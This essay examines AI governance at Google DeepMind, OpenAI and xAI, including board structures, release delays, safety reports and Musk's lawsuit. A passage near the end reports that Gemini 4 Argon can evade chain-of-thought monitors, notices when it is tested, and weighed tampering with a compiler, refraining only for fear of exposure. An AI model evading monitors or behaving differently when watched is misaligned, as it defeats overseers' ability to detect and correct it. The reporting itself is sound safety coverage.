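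Later events strengthened his argument. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business in late 2022, and less than five months later Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain (Google DeepMind, 2023). It could do that quickly because it owned both. But DeepMind's founders had wanted to limit Google's power to redirect the laboratory in the middle of a race. Pichai and the founders could agree on AI's importance and still draw opposite conclusions about who should control it.

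The Verge reports that Google also told DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense after all the money Google had put in. Past spending is a weak reason to keep control, because keeping control doesn't recover the money. A stronger argument is that Google had covered years of losses in the hope of a return and had no reason to give up that return just as it came closer.

Google's other objection was that independent directors might not have sound incentives. A director with no stake in the company gains nothing when a useful product succeeds but may be blamed if it does harm, so the safest vote is often no. A director with a stake in another company may have worse incentives. Hoffman, for instance, joined Microsoft's board in the same year that he offered to help DeepMind leave. Google had also already seen outsiders from the SpaceX meeting become competitors.

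This is a serious objection, but it applies at least as much to the review council that Google chose. The council's senior executives have careers, and usually shares, that depend on Google's success, which gives them a reason to approve what they review. Societies often want difficult decisions made by people with no financial stake, which is why judges may not own shares in companies that appear before them. Google could have reduced the risk by giving directors fixed terms and excluding anyone with ties to competitors.

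### Whether legal force would have been enough

Mallaby's book discusses DeepMind's failure alongside several others, including those of an outside panel for DeepMind's health business and OpenAI's nonprofit board. The Wire describes the book as a record of governance experiments that all failed. Hassabis has moved from formal structures to the more personal approach of being in the room when people make the decisions.

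Some of these cases are poor evidence that oversight doesn't work. In 2019 Google announced an external AI council with eight members and plans for four meetings that year. Google canceled it barely more than a week later because of controversy over some of the members, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). Bryson (2019), one of the members, writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the council was going to spend its entire first meeting testing a proposed policy on face recognition. Because Google abolished the council before it could give any advice, the case shows how insecure a body is when the company that creates it can also dissolve it, but not how well the members would have done the job.

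The health panel is more revealing because it scrutinized DeepMind itself. Suleyman set up the panel after DeepMind began building an app that warned hospital doctors when patients deteriorated. One member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a non-executive director. People familiar with the exchange told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed, and that Bracken quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly window-dressing. DeepMind said it did not recall the incident. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken had expected.

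If Bracken's account is accurate, DeepMind's leaders wanted outsiders to have power over Google but denied similar power to the outsiders watching DeepMind. They may have had sensible reasons, such as speed or doubts about the panel's expertise, but Google could have given the same reasons for resisting outside control.

In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health business, and DeepMind gave the hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's products or services. The panel couldn't stop the move, but the hospitals had some power over it. They were separate organizations that Google could not dismiss, and DeepMind said their contracts would transfer to Google only if they consented.

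The record supports a narrower conclusion than Mallaby's. Advisory bodies gave way when Google wanted something else, but Google at least had to ask an outside party that had a right to refuse. Nobody tested an independent board with legal power over Google, because Google never agreed to one.

A pessimist can reply that this was no accident. An owner has every reason to offer advice panels and refuse vetoes, because a binding check matters only when it stops the owner from doing something it wants to do. But DeepMind's position was much stronger before the 2014 sale than afterward, when its founders were asking Google to give back control it had already bought. With Facebook also bidding, DeepMind could have asked for a golden share, a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions, and placed it with a trust that Google didn't control. Governments have kept such shares in companies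 they privatized. Asking would have been risky, since Google might have withdrawn its offer and Hassabis needed its compute.

Legal power alone may not be enough. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. At DeepMind the staff might have sided with the people asking for restraint. But a board that controlled DeepMind's technology would still have depended on Google for the data centres to run it, unless the contract guaranteed access.

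After leaving DeepMind, Suleyman continued to experiment with company structures. He founded Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he defended such corporations as a way to try out new incentives and forms of governance. About six months later, he and most of Inflection's employees moved to Microsoft. Inflection's legal purpose applied only to the company, so it did not bind them there.

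### A seat at the table

Personal influence has some advantages over a board. Someone who works on a model every day notices problems that a board meeting once a quarter would miss, and can raise them before the company commits to a launch date. But that influence lasts only as long as the owner wants that person involved.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day operations and Gemini development, reporting directly to Pichai. In a message to staff, reproduced in the Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI, and that Hassabis would continue to advise on models and research.

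Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a small step in a continuing trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis may now have more influence over Alphabet as a whole. But Pichai, who had turned down the independent structure, now also directly supervises the person who runs the laboratory.

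Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at DeepMind, tried to use personal influence from a much more junior position. He spent months arguing inside the company against a military contract and sought help from Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Google signed the contract in April 2026, and Turner resigned in June. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he concludes that powerful people and institutions failed to keep their ethical promises under pressure, and he criticizes relying on personal trust in building such an important technology. This is the account of one disappointed employee, but Google had bought DeepMind on the condition that its work would not serve military purposes.

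DeepMind's London staff are now trying to gain power through a union. Their demands include an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed the bid for recognition. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would legally bind the company. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents.

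Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that about 1,200 employees would vote soon. A victory wouldn't automatically produce an ethics board. By default, British law requires an employer to bargain with a recognized union only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could respect the result and still refuse to discuss anything else. The employees' stronger threat may be to withhold work that Google needs, and some have considered "research strikes" on improvements to Gemini.

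Hassabis has also returned to the idea of an outside board, this time with government backing. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his July proposal for an industry-funded American standards body that would answer to the government. A majority of its board would be independent, compared with only three of nine members in the earlier DeepMind proposal. Companies would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The same rule would apply to Google's competitors, so Google would no longer have to fear being the only company that had let outsiders delay its products.

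## Google after Page, from holding back to catching up

When Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts in December 2019, Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, took over Alphabet as well. He inherited most of what Page thought advanced AI would require, including two leading laboratories, vast data centres and a search business profitable enough to pay for both. Three years later OpenAI, which had a few hundred employees, brought AI to wide public attention by releasing ChatGPT, a chatbot that relied on a technique Google's researchers had invented.

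### The chatbot Google kept to itself

That technique was the transformer, a type of neural network that relates each word in a passage to the others and can learn from enormous amounts of text. Google's researchers published it in a 2017 paper for anyone to use. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Brin (2025) said the company didn't take the paper very seriously and for years spent too little on the compute to build on it.

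By 2021 Google had LaMDA, a model that could hold an open-ended conversation. Small groups of outsiders could try it in a restricted app, but Google hadn't turned it into a product when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About two weeks later, Google employees asked their executives whether the company had missed its chance. 9to5Google (2022) reported that they were worried about falling behind even though Google had similar technology in-house.

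Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, conceded that ChatGPT met a real need. But he said that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to CNBC's report of the meeting, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. He and Pichai feared that a chatbot's mistakes would make people trust Google's other products less, Gizmodo reported.

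The argument that Google held back out of prudence starts with its size. Stanford's president, interviewing Brin in 2025, said Google handled 10 million searches a minute. If a chatbot had answered all of them and got one in a hundred wrong, it would have produced 100,000 false answers a minute. ChatGPT reached a million users in its first five days. If each of them asked ten questions a day and it made mistakes at the same rate, it would have produced 100,000 false answers a day. People also treated ChatGPT as a curiosity at first, while they had been looking up drug doses on Google for two decades.

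The argument that Google held back to protect itself starts with its income. Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside its search results. A chatbot that gives the answer directly leaves fewer places for advertisements, and each answer costs more to produce than a page of links. Google therefore had good reason not to encourage people to replace searches with less profitable chatbot answers. Reputational risk, the reason Dean gave, is also a risk to Google, although in this case Google's interest in avoiding it overlapped with the public's interest in accurate answers.

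Google's next move seems to favour the second explanation. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and an advertisement for it included a false claim about a space telescope. Google hadn't solved the problem Dean described in December, but waiting now put it at a greater disadvantage. Still, a prudent company might have made the same decision, because once ChatGPT was available, holding Bard back no longer protected people from false answers.

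Both explanations assume that Google knew how valuable its technology was. Brin said the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", but he also said it underinvested, which fear of embarrassment doesn't explain. A company that believed in chatbots but thought they weren't ready would have kept building bigger ones in private. DeepMind made a similar mistake around 2019, when it underestimated scaling laws, the regular improvement that comes from larger models and more data, according to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* on LessWrong.

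Google therefore probably delayed as much from misjudgement as from caution. Brin's admission is useful evidence because it embarrasses his own company, though he held no executive post during the last three of those years.

### Code red

Nolan writes that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search business. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Pichai had called in Page and Brin to go over the company's plans. The LessWrong reviewer, drawing on Mallaby's book, says OpenAI had released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar.

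If that is right, a rumour about one company led a second to abandon its caution, and a third followed. Each laboratory's restraint had depended on the others holding back. Five months after ChatGPT came out, Demis Hassabis told Mallaby that it was wartime and that "OpenAI and Microsoft have literally parked the tanks on the lawn".

Pichai merged Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Dean had co-founded Google Brain in the United States in 2011, and it had worked separately from DeepMind in London. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined Google DeepMind, and Dean became its chief scientist. The two groups had each been training large models and could now share people and chips. According to *Google DeepMind started moving faster by acting like a startup*, Hassabis has since credited the catch-up largely to pooling what Google already had, including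 compute.

Hassabis had spent years trying to move DeepMind away from Google, but the merger gave him a larger team and more influence over the whole company's AI strategy, as ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* noted at the time. In exchange, he took responsibility for Google's products while it was racing its rivals.

Brin came out of retirement to work on Gemini, the family of models that replaced LaMDA and its successors. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on" and that the engineer had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. A Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, regularly visited California and covered both time zones.

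Brin wants Google to move faster. In a memo that leaked in February 2025, he told Gemini's staff that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot of productivity" and that Google should stop building "nanny products". Pichai is chief executive, but Brin and Page together have enough votes to replace the board that employs him.

### A company that can afford to come second

Google's current strategy is to put Gemini wherever it already has customers. People use Gemini in search, on Android phones and in Workspace, the company's email and office software, and businesses buy it through Google's cloud. Google trained Gemini 4 on its own AI chips, called TPUs, which Brin said date back about twelve years. Pichai calls the combination a "full AI stack". In August 2026 he told staff that the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*).

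Owning every layer lowers Google's costs and gives it several ways to earn money from AI. A rival that rents chips pays for the chipmaker's and the cloud provider's profits, while Google avoids much of that cost. Google can charge for a model directly, give it away and sell advertisements, or rent its computers to other AI companies. When Dean and three other senior researchers left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, Google invested in the company and became its cloud provider.

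The results so far support the view of Micah Hill-Smith, who benchmarks AI models, that Google could do well without the best model. In July 2026, Google's newest flagship model was overdue and its available models trailed those of several rivals. Its cloud division still reported record results that month, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*.

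Google's hold on its existing users protects it best on tasks where a small difference in model quality matters little. Suppose a rival's model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and Google's gets it right 92% of the time. Someone asking a single question would barely notice the difference, and probably wouldn't move their email and calendar to another company for it. But if a programmer hands over a job with 20 steps, all of which must go right, the rival's model would succeed 36% of the time and Google's only 19%.

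Google fell behind on long coding jobs. One engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals worked on coding and on agents, models that carry out a task by themselves. Coding tools then became the basis for products that organize files and draft documents for people who don't program. Protecting search contributed to Google's fall to second place, although the money from search also allowed the company to survive there.

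Page had predicted that AI would need a lot of computation and few clever algorithms. In his Stanford talk, Brin said that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute over the past decade or so. If Brin is right, Google's data centres protect it less than Page expected, because a researcher with a good idea can take it to a competitor.

### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google briefly caught up. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, outperformed its rivals, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. At Google's developer conference the following May, Pichai promised a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June. Cai writes in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that by then Google's leaders were promoting their models' low cost more than what the models could do.

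Google missed a June release target for Gemini 3.5 Pro, then another in mid-July. In one week in June, it lost Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid billions to hire Shazeer and his team away from a start-up. Staff gave Nolan several reasons for such departures, including frustration at being behind and hopes of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public.

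Google never released the model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, said that it "took a little bit of a step back" and focused on its smaller, faster Flash models, according to BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap*. Some employees partly blamed low morale, and engineers blamed the neglect of coding. None of them described the delay as a safety decision.

Pichai announced on 5 August that Hassabis would move from chief executive to chairman. Dean's departure became public the same day, and Alphabet's shares fell 4%. A spokesperson said the two moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Hassabis told staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture, while Kavukcuoglu called for "absolute intention and velocity" in a message, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis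 is stepping aside*.

Dean's explanation fits poorly with Page's theory that Google was the best home for patient research. He told The New York Times that his new company, a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop, might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, and suggested that leaving a public company gave him more room to do so. Google's super-voting shares protect its founders from impatient shareholders, but they hadn't given Dean, its most senior researcher, the freedom he wanted.

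DeepMind engineers saw the change as a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One told Nolan that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. According to a Greek summary, insider.gr's *Google*, the Financial Times also reported that control was moving to Silicon Valley, that the culture was shifting from scientific research to products, and that Brin was gaining influence. Google denied that power was moving and said that Hassabis and much of the laboratory's leadership would stay in London.

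Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. That fits the engineers' account better than Google's. If Kavukcuoglu was already in charge, power had moved before August and the announcement made the change official.

Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View, and his title is senior vice president instead of chief executive. He is also Google's chief AI architect. Hassabis will have few direct reports. Cai's source said that senior people in Google's cloud business welcomed the appointment because they expected Gemini to become more product-oriented. Kavukcuoglu could still leave researchers free to choose their own projects, as Google promises, but he is closer to the business than Hassabis was.

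Google released Argon, the first version of Gemini 4, to a small group of vetted cybersecurity partners on 30 September. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some employees had found the model lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate. Argon scored 68.9% on the Vals benchmark of finance, coding, legal and tax work, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (67.0%) and GPT-6 Astra (63.1%), according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*.

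Google said it had to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file hijack a model, before releasing Gemini 4 Argon more widely. It also wanted better monitoring for misaligned behaviour and stronger sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run. Google joined the US government's voluntary process for giving officials early access, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. It released the model to everyone else on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

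Google still holds models back, but its 2026 delay lasted 13 days, while LaMDA waited more than a year with no release date. The recent delay is easier to justify as a safety measure because it had clearer aims and gave defenders a head start on fixing software flaws. Outsiders can't easily judge whether two weeks was long enough.

### Safety work during the race

Google also made its best-known ethical promise under Pichai. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, the company published its AI Principles, which listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Pichai said then that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, so the pledge was narrower than the ban on military use that DeepMind's founders had obtained in 2014.

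Google deleted the list in February 2025. Hassabis, who had once insisted on the wider ban, defended the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior vice president. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

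The case for the revision is reasonable. The same general-purpose model can summarize a hospital's records and an army's supply reports, so a list of forbidden products is harder to apply than it was in 2018. If authoritarian states give their armies advanced AI, democracies may need it too. But employees could hold Google to the old wording by pointing to a weapon and saying that the company had promised not to build it. The new wording calls for "appropriate" oversight, and Google decides what is appropriate. Fourteen months after the deletion, Google let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan traces the union campaign at DeepMind's London office back to the change in the principles.

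In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. Google said that the release was experimental and that the card would come with the full version. It published a short card about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that the card contained little about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the safety commitments it had signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

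Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to be open about their safety work, but there is no deadline for each model, so whether Google breached the commitments depends on how one reads them. Either way, Google's defence that the release was experimental is weak. That label does not protect the people already using the model, and a model card is meant to let outsiders check the company's judgement while their findings can still make a difference.

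Google did better with Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach on the day of the general release, alongside a 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi welcomed the report's length but complained that Google switched between older models in its comparisons, so that Argon always came out ahead. The report was also published too late to inform any decision about use inside the company. Google's head of Gemini products told Mills that many employees had been relying on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems in the weeks before its unveiling.

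In early September, Google moved a team of about 90 people who work on responsible AI out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Reviewers who don't answer to the head of the laboratory may find it easier to object to a launch. But global affairs has its own reasons to play down bad news, and reviewers who work further from the engineers may hear about problems later.

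Google's remaining safety researchers study both misuse and loss of control. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of users. It also covers the automation of AI research and cheating by the model, such as following the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. Google found that AI was taking over parts of the work at DeepMind, but that people remained involved and research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

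Much of the work on loss of control depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Automated monitors scan this text and the model's actions for signs of trouble and alert a response team if they find any. Google avoids training Gemini directly against these monitors, because a model trained that way could learn to hide bad intentions without giving them up.

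Argon can often evade the monitors when it has a reason to, thezvi reports, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. It also recognizes that it is being tested more often than earlier Gemini models did. In one piece of reasoning, it decided not to tamper with a compiler, the program that turns code into working software, because it would end up in a research paper as a famous example of a deceptive AI. That reason might not apply if it thought no researcher was watching.

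## Elon Musk's case for a counterweight to Google

In 2015, Elon Musk didn't think any of Google's competitors in AI research could match it. By his estimate, Google had about three-quarters of the world's AI talent, along with plenty of money and computers. He thought advanced AI might kill everyone, and his arguments with Larry Page had convinced him that Page, who controlled Google, wasn't taking the danger seriously. In July 2023, Musk recalled concluding, "We need some kind of counterweight here" (Hawley, *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe’s Biggest Mysteries*).

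The argument can hold even if Page meant well and extinction is unlikely. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% and a year of careful work would halve it. With eight billion people alive, that year would save 200 million lives on average, but an owner who isn't worried won't fund it. If he also employs most of the experts, a researcher who thinks a system is dangerous has few other places to build a safer one, and a government that wants a second opinion has hardly anyone to ask. A rival laboratory would help with both problems even if it never overtook Google.

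The argument assumes that someone will build advanced AI anyway. Otherwise it would be safer to stop Google than to compete with it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email that Sam Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anyone who trusts himself more than the current leader can make the same argument, and two years later OpenAI's founders were worrying about Musk much as he had worried about Google.

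### From DeepMind to OpenAI

According to Isaacson's biography, Musk and the investor Luke Nosek first tried to raise enough money to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Their plan would have given one of the best AI laboratories a different owner, but it would not have created a new laboratory to compete with Google.

In his email, Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware. They announced OpenAI that December. Musk later said he had wanted the opposite of Google DeepMind, which to him meant a nonprofit that published its work. A nonprofit has no shareholders expecting a return, and no single company can keep the technology for itself if everyone can use it.

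Musk's two fears need different remedies, though. Publishing the technology helps if the danger is that one company will control AI. But if the technology itself is dangerous, publishing gives it to people who may be less careful than Google. OpenAI's original design dealt mainly with the first fear.

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI has put his contribution at less than $45 million and other donors' contributions at more than $90 million. By OpenAI's figures, he was an important donor but supplied at most about a third of the money.

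### The fight for control

By early 2017 OpenAI's researchers had realized that this was far too little, because training a system to play the video game Dota needed much more compute than they had expected. OpenAI has published a timeline of the months that followed, which is one side's account in a lawsuit but quotes emails written at the time. In June Musk asked for the cheapest way to ensure compute was not a constraint. In July Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told him that AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. Musk's present AI business had capital expenditures of $12.7 billion in 2025 alone, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

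A charity could not hope to raise billions of dollars a year, so the founders discussed creating a for-profit company. In a separate account, OpenAI says that Musk agreed a for-profit was necessary and wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive.

In September, Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, objected in an email to Musk titled "Honest Thoughts". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that they told him the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, they wrote, but the negotiations had shown them how much it mattered to him. They said they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". They therefore argued that OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if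 he chose to, according to *OpenAI Email Archives*.

Musk's position was reasonably defensible, because a small laboratory chasing Google needs someone who can make quick decisions. By OpenAI's own account, he asked for *initial* control of the board, which suggests that he expected to give some of it up. But control of an AI laboratory becomes more valuable as its technology improves, so Musk would have had to give it up when it was worth most, and a majority owner can usually refuse to do that.

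Sutskever and Brockman didn't fully trust Altman either. They asked why he wanted to be chief executive and whether he had "political goals". Their objection to putting one person in charge applied to both men.

Musk replied the same day that he had had enough. In an email published in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he wrote that they could either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for their start-up. The email supports his later claim that he donated to a charity that he expected to remain one. It also shows him insisting on a nonprofit only after the talks about a for-profit company had broken down.

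Reid Hoffman covered the gap in funding, according to OpenAI. In early 2018, Musk then proposed folding the laboratory into Tesla, his electric car company. Tesla had revenue and could raise money from investors, so it might have paid for the compute. But it was also a listed company with Musk as its chief executive. Joining it would have made OpenAI answerable to shareholders, which it was founded to avoid, and put Musk in charge, which the other founders had just refused to do.

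The founders rejected the merger, and Musk left the board in 2018. OpenAI says he told them that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. In an email that OpenAI later published, he warned that the effort "needs billions per year immediately or forget it".

Musk was right about how much money OpenAI would need. It created a for-profit arm, took billions of dollars from Microsoft and stopped publishing its most advanced models. Musk has called the company "super closed source" and "voracious for profit". His complaint fairly describes how far OpenAI moved from its original design, but a laboratory inside Tesla would also have had to serve a large company's shareholders.

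### Spectator or participant

Musk didn't start a direct rival to Google or OpenAI until five years later, when he incorporated xAI in March 2023. That same month, he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on more powerful AI systems for six months. According to Dazed, some people suspected that he wanted time for xAI to catch up. He may have been sincere, since he had been warning about AI for years, but xAI had no model yet and a pause would have done it little harm.

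When Musk launched xAI publicly in July 2023, he said AGI was going to happen and he would have little influence over the outcome as a spectator. He said that by taking part he could offer an alternative that was "hopefully better" than Google DeepMind or OpenAI and Microsoft. He also said that competition makes companies honest and that it was dangerous for one company to dominate AI.

He also still wanted regulation, although he admitted it would be difficult to enforce. He answered the objection that China would race ahead of a regulated United States by saying he had warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence could end up in charge of their country. He said that the Communist Party did not want to be subservient to a machine, and that the argument "did resonate".

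The case for xAI was weaker than the case for OpenAI in 2015. Google no longer dominated the field, and OpenAI had more public attention than Google, as well as Microsoft's money. With several strong competitors already, there was no monopoly for a new company to break, so it would help mainly if it were safer than the others or made them safer. xAI's value as a precaution therefore depends on how it plans to make AI safe.

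### Truth and curiosity as safeguards

Musk planned to build a "maximally curious" AI that seeks the truth. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to keep people around because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity". He said all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined were probably less interesting than people. According to The Decoder (2023), that April he had compared the relationship between AI and people to the one between people and chimpanzees, which people respect and would not exterminate. Verdict reported that he presented the idea only as the best he could come up with for AI safety.

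He also argued against teaching an AI a fixed morality because someone could invert it. He called this the Waluigi problem, after the villain Nintendo created as the opposite of its hero Luigi. A model that has learned in detail what a good assistant does has also learned what a bad one would do. He was particularly worried about training a model to say things it doesn't believe, and gave the example of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew after its makers tell it to lie.

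The argument about lying has merit. People have to find out what a dangerous system is planning before they can correct it, and a model that has learned to give false answers to please its makers may also give them about its plans. A model that reliably reported its beliefs would be much easier to supervise.

But seeking the truth is different from telling it. A good spy, for example, works hard to discover the facts and then lies about them. The company's prospectus defines truth seeking as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", which covers finding things out but not reporting them. The Waluigi problem also applies to any trait that a developer trains into a model, so someone who can turn a kind model cruel can presumably also make a truthful model lie.

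A more basic objection is that knowing the truth doesn't determine a system's goals. A doctor and a poisoner can agree on how much of a drug will kill a patient, and learning more chemistry won't change the poisoner's mind. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that facts alone can't establish what anyone should do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has applied a similar idea to AI in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. On this view, an AI could understand that people don't want to die and still give that no weight.

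Musk argues that curiosity supplies the missing goal, since a curious system would try to learn and people are worth learning about. His comparison of people with asteroids understates the difficulty. A superintelligence would be choosing between people and other uses for the land, energy and materials they use, some of which might interest it more. It also wouldn't need everyone, because if it could learn nearly all it wanted to know from a million people, the other eight billion would be taking up resources it could use for other research, such as building telescopes.

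An AI's interest in humanity wouldn't guarantee good treatment either. Scientists are interested in laboratory mice and still experiment on them. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests, and the chimpanzees have no say in what happens to the forests that remain. If superintelligent AI treated people as people treat chimpanzees, humanity might survive but would have lost control of its future.

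Training a model to seek the truth is also hard when people disagree about what is true. The developer can only reward answers that its staff or its automated checks accept as true, so the model may learn to give whatever answers they accept, true or not. TechRadar's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup to, naturally, understand the universe* suggested at the launch that users might get "Elon Musk's version of the truth", pointing out that Twitter, under Musk, had complied with government censorship demands and banned an account that used public data to track his jet.

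Finally, the theory addresses loss of control but does very little to prevent misuse. A perfectly truthful model would give an accurate answer to someone who asked how to make a nerve agent. xAI can train its model, Grok, to refuse without making it lie, but the company then has to decide which answers are too harmful to give. Musk hoped to avoid that kind of moral judgement. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that xAI's choices so far include modes of Grok that produce raunchy images and speech with fewer safety filters.

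xAI has also lost many of the people who were supposed to put the theory into practice. Half of its founding team had left by February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led the company's research and safety work, announced his departure that month.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He told the jury "It's not OK to steal a charity" and accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying a charitable mission and getting rich from it. Brockman revealed during the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk wanted Altman off the board and asked the court to award the damages to OpenAI's charitable arm.

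Roytburg reports that Musk, the first witness, retold the story of Page's insult and added that Page had predicted AI would bring about a utopia. Musk also said he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety.

According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, Musk testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. When Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, he answered that a company seeking a profit couldn't be safe. By that standard xAI isn't safe either, since Musk acknowledged that it is for-profit. He avoided elaborating because SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, was preparing to go public and securities rules limited what he could say.

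Musk's lawyers tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Savitt confronted Musk with a remark calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" The term is an informal name for a model card and may have confused him, but xAI publishes model cards itself.

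Savitt also suggested that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk replied that reading such material doesn't make a person racist or sexist. This is true of most adults, who already have views of their own, but a language model's behavior comes from the text it is trained on, and developers have to correct the bad behavior afterwards.

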